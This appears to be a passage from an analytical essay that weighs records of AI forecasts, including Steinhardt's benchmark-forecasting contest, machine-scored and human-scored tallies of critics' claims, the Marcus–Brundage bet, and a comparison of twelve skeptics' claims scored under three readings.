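Dreyfus had a stronger case against W. Ross Ashby, a leading cyberneticist. Ashby had praised a program for finding a geometry proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The proof showed that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, around the year 300.

Companies have also changed what they mean by AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024, The Information reported that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead defined it as OpenAI systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The companies had an independent reason for the change, because a contract needs a condition that accountants can check. But a company could earn that much with software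 that falls far short of the charter's definition, so the public would learn very little from an announcement that it had achieved "AGI" under the contract.

Promoters made several errors over Alexander's image bet, which he later acknowledged. The first was his premature claim of victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was also overconfident, giving a 90 percent chance of a win that did not come that year. When Vitor conceded in 2025, he complained about the early announcement and said that Alexander had slightly changed the terms to get around the models' limitations. Alexander passed on these criticisms in *Open Thread 390*.

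Marcus's more important objection was to how Alexander described his win. The bet was about five specific prompts, but Alexander called it a bet that AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus called this a motte and bailey, an argument in which someone proves a modest claim and then takes credit for a much bolder one. Alexander answered that ChatGPT-4o could also draw other scenes of about the same difficulty, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation. This supports a claim about scenes of that difficulty, but "master" implies much more, and the model still failed on harder scenes.

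In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of almost two decades of political forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had failed often said that the conditions for the forecast hadn't been met, that it had almost come true, or that they were wrong only about the timing. People on both sides of the argument about deep learning use these defenses. Hinton blamed his timing, Brooks at first didn't count taxis with remote helpers, and Marcus can say that no company has built a plain, larger GPT-3.

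Tetlock recognized that any of these defenses may be correct in a particular case. He was suspicious because experts used them much more often after failures than after successes, even though after a success they could equally have said that they had almost been wrong.

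## Attempts to score the predictions

Excuses like these are harder to make when someone else has fixed the question, the measure and the date in advance. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did this in August 2021 for three tests of ability and one of performance under adversarial attack. This is the closest anyone has come to comparing the two kinds of claim on equal terms, although he wasn't trying to test the skeptics.

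### The 2021 forecasting contest

Steinhardt's group asked 60 to 70 forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities, to predict the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which Google later tested Minerva. The best system in 2021 solved 6.9 percent of them. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and Something Something v2 tests whether a system recognizes what is happening in a short video. The fourth measure was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is how often a system correctly classifies small photographs that an attacker may have altered slightly.

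| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

In the contest, progress exceeded the forecast on all three tests of ability and fell short only on robustness. Loose wording can't explain this, because the same people answered four questions with the same form and deadline. The contest is therefore better evidence of a real difference between progress on ability and progress on robustness than any comparison of essays.

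This is still only one robustness benchmark, and the miss was small. The result fell within the range that the forecasters as a group considered plausible, while the MATH and MMLU results fell outside the group's 90 percent intervals. The shortfall looks larger relative to the progress they expected. Robust accuracy was 65.87 percent in 2020, and they predicted a rise of about 4.5 points, but it rose by less than one.

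The forecasters' large underestimate on MATH also depends on timing, because Minerva's result came out on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed. The best score before that was about 7 percent, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH as well as about robustness. But they expected only 21 percent by June 2023, so their underestimate would still have become obvious soon afterward.

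Measuring the misses in time gives a fairer comparison. The forecasters expected MATH to reach 52 percent in June 2025, so the 2022 result came almost three years early. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6 percent. Robust accuracy passed its June 2022 forecast in 2023, roughly a year late, and the best figure on the leaderboard since June 2024 has been 75.28 percent. On this evidence, performance on MATH improved much faster than informed forecasters expected, while robustness improved somewhat more slowly than they expected.

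A forecasting contest with fixed dates still needs rules about which systems count, because those rules determine what forecasters are predicting. In August 2023 researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3 percent on MATH when it could run code. That result didn't count because the rules did not allow systems a calculator, just as students in math competitions don't have one.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average prize was about $20 per question. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but very probably not the MATH one. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a prediction of the MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a 25 percent chance that the 2026 score would be higher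 than the one Minerva reached four years before that date.

### Whether other forecasters underestimated progress

Steinhardt was surprised too. He had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were aggressive, and when his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. People with theories of intelligence quite different from Marcus's also badly underestimated language models in 2021, so a failed prediction from that period is only weak evidence against the theory behind it.

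The error was smaller the following year, at least among careful forecasters. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The results fell near the middle of his ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right but again greatly underestimated MMLU.

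Steinhardt had also given reasons for expecting scores to rise. For MMLU, he expected general improvements in language models to matter more than work aimed at the test. He was right, since GPT-4 set the record with five examples in its prompt and no special training. That supports premise 2, the claim that scale was the main cause, although OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. The MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics, and Steinhardt guessed that a good part of the gain had come from learning to write out solutions step by step.

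The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, in which specialists in AI and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on general questions, debated and revised their predictions. In the first round, the superforecasters put a 5 percent chance on a MATH score above 55 percent in 2024. Models had passed 55 percent by mid-2023. The specialists did better, perhaps because more of them had heard about Minerva, which came out as the first round was closing. Their final median forecast for 2024 was 80 percent.

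By 2025 the systematic underestimate had mostly disappeared from benchmark forecasts, at least among enthusiasts. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so their views were very far from Marcus's.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
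|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Both groups underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised the forecast to about $19 billion at most.

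None of the five benchmarks tests whether a model resists attack or succeeds repeatedly on the same task. The survey therefore can't show whether people who forecast ability well would have forecast reliability equally well. Steinhardt's single robustness question remains the only direct comparison of the two kinds of forecast.

By contrast, bolder predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor scored twelve that people had made between 2023 and 2025. Nine were overestimates, including Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one person. Another, Jack Gallagher's prediction that researchers would mostly stop using a standard training algorithm, was partly correct. Taylor marked only one, by Marcus, as simply correct.

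The remaining prediction was Taylor's own, and it underestimated AI. In 2023 she gave a puzzle about a 20-word sequence with certain repeated words, and predicted that even if models solved that exact puzzle, they would still fail at a similar task that people find easy. She later judged this false. Her prediction has the same structure as Marcus's complaint about fixing published examples, except that she gave hers a date.

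Taylor calls her list a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot to happen. The same selection problem affects the skeptics' record, but here it makes the optimists look worse. Even an accurate list of failed predictions that something would never happen, or would happen next year, is therefore weak evidence about which side is usually right.

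### A machine-scored record of Marcus

One way to avoid selection is to score everything a person has written. For *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, David Goldblatt (2026) extracted 2,218 claims he considered testable from all 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Language models then compared each claim with the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong when the evidence could be checked, and that his specific technical criticisms were his best claims.

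The results differed by topic. Goldblatt wrote in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage copied, that the models had marked 57 percent of 120 claims about hallucination as supported and 41 percent of 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted. These shares aren't directly comparable, since a claim that isn't contradicted may be unsettled. He added that the evidence was most strongly against the claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and that Marcus had made more of these claims as the contradictions accumulated.

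The claims about unreliability did well and the claims about limits did badly, which looks like the pattern in question. But a claim that models still hallucinate is usually weak, because it only requires that some failures occur, not that they occur at a particular rate. Its success therefore means little. The dataset's topics can't test premise 4, that the contrast isn't due to wording, unless claims that specify a failure rate are first separated from claims that don't.

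The scoring is also hard to trust, because no person checked the verdicts. Goldblatt ran one procedure with Claude and one with ChatGPT. The main results come from Claude, which judged all 2,218 claims without recording its sources or reasons. Another Hacker News reader asked why Claude had marked as supported a 2023 claim that driver-assistance systems were nowhere near handling real-world complexity. Goldblatt acknowledged that the file contained no evidence for any individual verdict and was closer to a "structured first draft", but he argued that the overall distribution of verdicts was informative even if particular ones were wrong.

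That defense works only if the errors are roughly random. If Claude tends to accept any criticism that sounds cautious, thousands of verdicts will lean the same way, and adding more claims won't correct the bias. In *LLM disagreement*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, five leading models rated 997 claims on a scale from true to false. The models did not all give the same rating on 63 percent of the claims. On 23 percent, two models were at least two steps apart, as "true" and "mixed" are. Lenz sells fact-checking, and its users' claims may have been harder or easier to rate than Marcus's, so these figures don't transfer directly, but they do show that a single model's verdict is unreliable.

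Another problem is deciding what to count. The 2,218 claims average almost five per post, and someone who repeats a point every week for four years will get about 200 entries for it. Readers of the file also found trivial observations among the supported claims, such as that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Marcus was right about that, but it shouldn't raise his score as a forecaster.

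### Human scorers and older predictions

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu checked a smaller set of claims himself. Zitron is a popular critic of the AI industry, and most of his predictions are about companies, money and users. Luu asked ChatGPT to suggest predictions without favoring correct or incorrect ones. He then read the original posts and removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread or that couldn't have turned out false. He found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong.

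For example, in November 2024 Zitron called Meta a dying company, but its revenue grew 22 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in the first half of 2026. He also thought Google's goal of 500 million users for its chatbot, Gemini, was so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. These failed predictions don't count against either kind of claim about deep learning, because a company can make money even if its models are limited or unreliable.

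In 2024, Zitron used a claim about unreliability to support a claim about performance limits. He argued that hallucinations were already about as rare as they would ever be, and that this capped what AI could do. Luu considers both parts wrong, because developers weren't yet making wide use of the ways they had to catch errors, such as running a program and trying again until it passed its tests. Models can still hallucinate while doing far more than they could in 2024.

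Luu excluded Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It came true, but a company that spends more than it earns has hardly any other options. Weak tail claims should be excluded too. Luu also noticed that Zitron, after several misses, wrote that attaching dates to predictions wasn't very useful and then made fewer dated ones. If a critic does this, the failures in their record will all come from older predictions.

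Luu clearly can't stand Zitron's writing. He discloses his views, expects that his review contains errors, and changed one entry when a reader pointed out that it probably concerned GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. Those are good habits, but nobody else scored the same claims independently, so we can't tell how much a friendlier judge would have disagreed.

Judges can score the same predictions very differently. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long claimed that 86 percent of a set of his predictions were accurate, but when Luu scored the same set, he got 7 percent. *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions* (2014), by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reported that volunteer assessors judged fewer than half of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 to be correct. The paper also reported that predictions of human-level AI most often put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when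 they were made, and that this pattern held for experts, non-experts and forecasts that had already failed.

### Marcus's bets with Musk and Brundage

A bet leaves less room for interpretation, since two people with opposite interests agree on the terms. In 2022, after Musk suggested that AGI might arrive by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. Alexander wrote at the time, in a post excerpted on a page titled *Gary Marcus*, that people who argue about AGI can never agree on a definition. Marcus avoided this problem by naming five tasks: following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them in 2029.

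Others added money to bring the offer to $500,000, but Musk never accepted. The five predictions can still be scored as forecasts. Marcus required accuracy for the film and reliability for the novel and the code, so those three tasks test reliability as well as ability, while cooking and proofs mainly test ability. To prove Marcus wrong on at least three tasks, AI would have to succeed on at least one that demands reliability.

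At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left a policy job at OpenAI. The bet covers ten tasks and runs until the end of 2027. If AI can do eight of them by then, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000.

| Task | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarize it without inventing anything | Ability and reliability |
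| Reliably answer questions about a new novel | Ability and reliability |
| Write short biographies without obvious hallucinations | Ability and reliability |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Ability and reliability |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Ability and reliability |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Mainly ability, over a wide range |
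| Turn arbitrary written proofs into a checkable form | Mainly ability, over a wide range |
| Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize | Ability |
| Write screenplays that could win an Oscar | Ability |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Ability |

Five of the ten tasks explicitly require reliability, but Marcus could win even if AI succeeded at all of them. Brundage can lose only two tasks, so he loses the bet if AI fails at the book, the screenplay and the discovery, even if models stop fabricating legal cases. Marcus could therefore win because the claims about performance limits held up, whether or not the claims about unreliability did. A win for Brundage would be more informative, because AI would have to succeed at three or more of the five tasks that require reliability.

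In 2025 Marcus also predicted that no single system would be able to do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. This was the forecast Taylor marked as correct. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not four of the ten. GPT-6 Astra's success with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 has since made the video game task look more achievable, although those games are much smaller than commercial ones. The bet remains open.

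### Twelve claims scored three ways

Scoring the same claims under several sets of rules is the easiest way to see how a judge's choices affect the results. The scoring below covers twelve claims that can reasonably be assessed now, which excludes those due in 2027 or later. The twelve include Vitor's bet that image generators would still fail in June 2025 to draw most of Alexander's five scenes, and Brooks's prediction that driverless taxis would not serve ten major American cities before 2025.

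A *literal* reading keeps every tense and hedge, so a remark about current systems, or one containing "may", is not a forecast and isn't scored. A *generous* reading gives the skeptic the benefit of every reasonable doubt and counts a remark about current systems as correct if it was true when made. A *strict* reading treats each remark as the forecast most readers would have taken from it and settles doubts against the skeptic.

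| Claim | Kind | Literal | Generous | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet, 2019: existing machine learning can't approach ARC | Ceiling | No forecast | Held | Failed |
| Marcus and Davis, 2020: the story of Penny and Jack's top is beyond AI | Ceiling | No forecast | Held | Failed |
| LeCun, 2022: no text model will learn that objects move with a table | Ceiling | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning may be reaching its scaling limits | Ceiling | No forecast | Held | Failed |
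| Vitor, 2022: most of five complex scenes will defeat image models in 2025 | Ceiling (mixed) | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Marcus, 2025: no system will do more than four of ten tasks that year | Ceiling (mixed) | Held | Held | Held |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988: a network's design doesn't guarantee that it combines parts | Weak tail | Held | Held | Failed |
| Marcus, 2018: networks are easy to fool | Weak tail | No forecast | Held | Held |
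| *Hallucination is Inevitable*, 2024: every language model will hallucinate | Weak tail | Held | Held | Held |
| LeCun: errors compound exponentially over long answers | Tail | Failed | Held | Failed |
| Marcus, 2022: rare errors make deep learning unfit where lives depend on it | Tail | No forecast | Held | Failed |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis in ten major US cities before 2025 | Tail (mixed) | Held | Held | Held |

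Several of these verdicts are debatable. Marcus's remark about scaling limits holds if read generously, because larger pretraining runs alone did little for the first ARC puzzles. If he meant that bigger models would stop improving much, it looks wrong given GPT-4. LeCun's argument about errors is wrong if taken literally because he left out checking and repair, though it fits some hard puzzles. The remark about rare errors is wrong if read strictly, because Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, though a generous judge could reply that those cars don't rely on deep learning alone.

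The next table shows the share of each kind of claim that held, leaving out claims without a verdict. "Switched" means that Vitor's claim counts as a tail claim, because it concerns combining parts, and Brooks's counts as a ceiling claim, because it concerns the level of service that companies would reach by a given date.

| Rules | Literal: ceiling / tail | Generous: ceiling / tail | Strict: ceiling / tail |
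|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve claims | 1 of 3 / 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 / 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 / 3 of 6 |
| Weak tail claims dropped | 1 of 3 / 1 of 2 | 4 of 6 / 3 of 3 | 1 of 6 / 1 of 3 |
| Two claims switched | 2 of 3 / 2 of 4 | 5 of 6 / 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 / 2 of 6 |
| Weak claims dropped and two switched | 2 of 3 / 0 of 2 | 5 of 6 / 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 / 0 of 3 |

With all twelve claims included, the tail claims score 33 to 42 percentage points higher than the ceiling claims, depending on the reading. Dropping the three weak claims cuts this lead to 17 points on the literal and strict readings but doesn't change it on the generous one. Switching the two mixed claims removes the lead, even with the weak claims included. With both changes, the ceiling claims score higher on all three readings.

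Which claims are switched matters as much as whether any are. Vitor's claim failed and Brooks's held, so exchanging them helps one side and hurts the other. Marcus's four-task forecast is just as mixed as Vitor's claim, but it held, so exchanging it for Brooks's would leave every number in the first row unchanged.

Even the original lead could easily be luck. If someone assigned the labels "ceiling" and "tail" to these claims at random, keeping the number of each the same, the tail claims would do at least this well 37 percent of the time on the literal reading, 23 percent on the generous one and 27 percent on the strict one. The twelve claims are also among the best known, so they aren't the fair sample these figures assume. A better study would collect several hundred claims, have people who don't know the outcomes sort them by kind, and give each claim to at least two judges.
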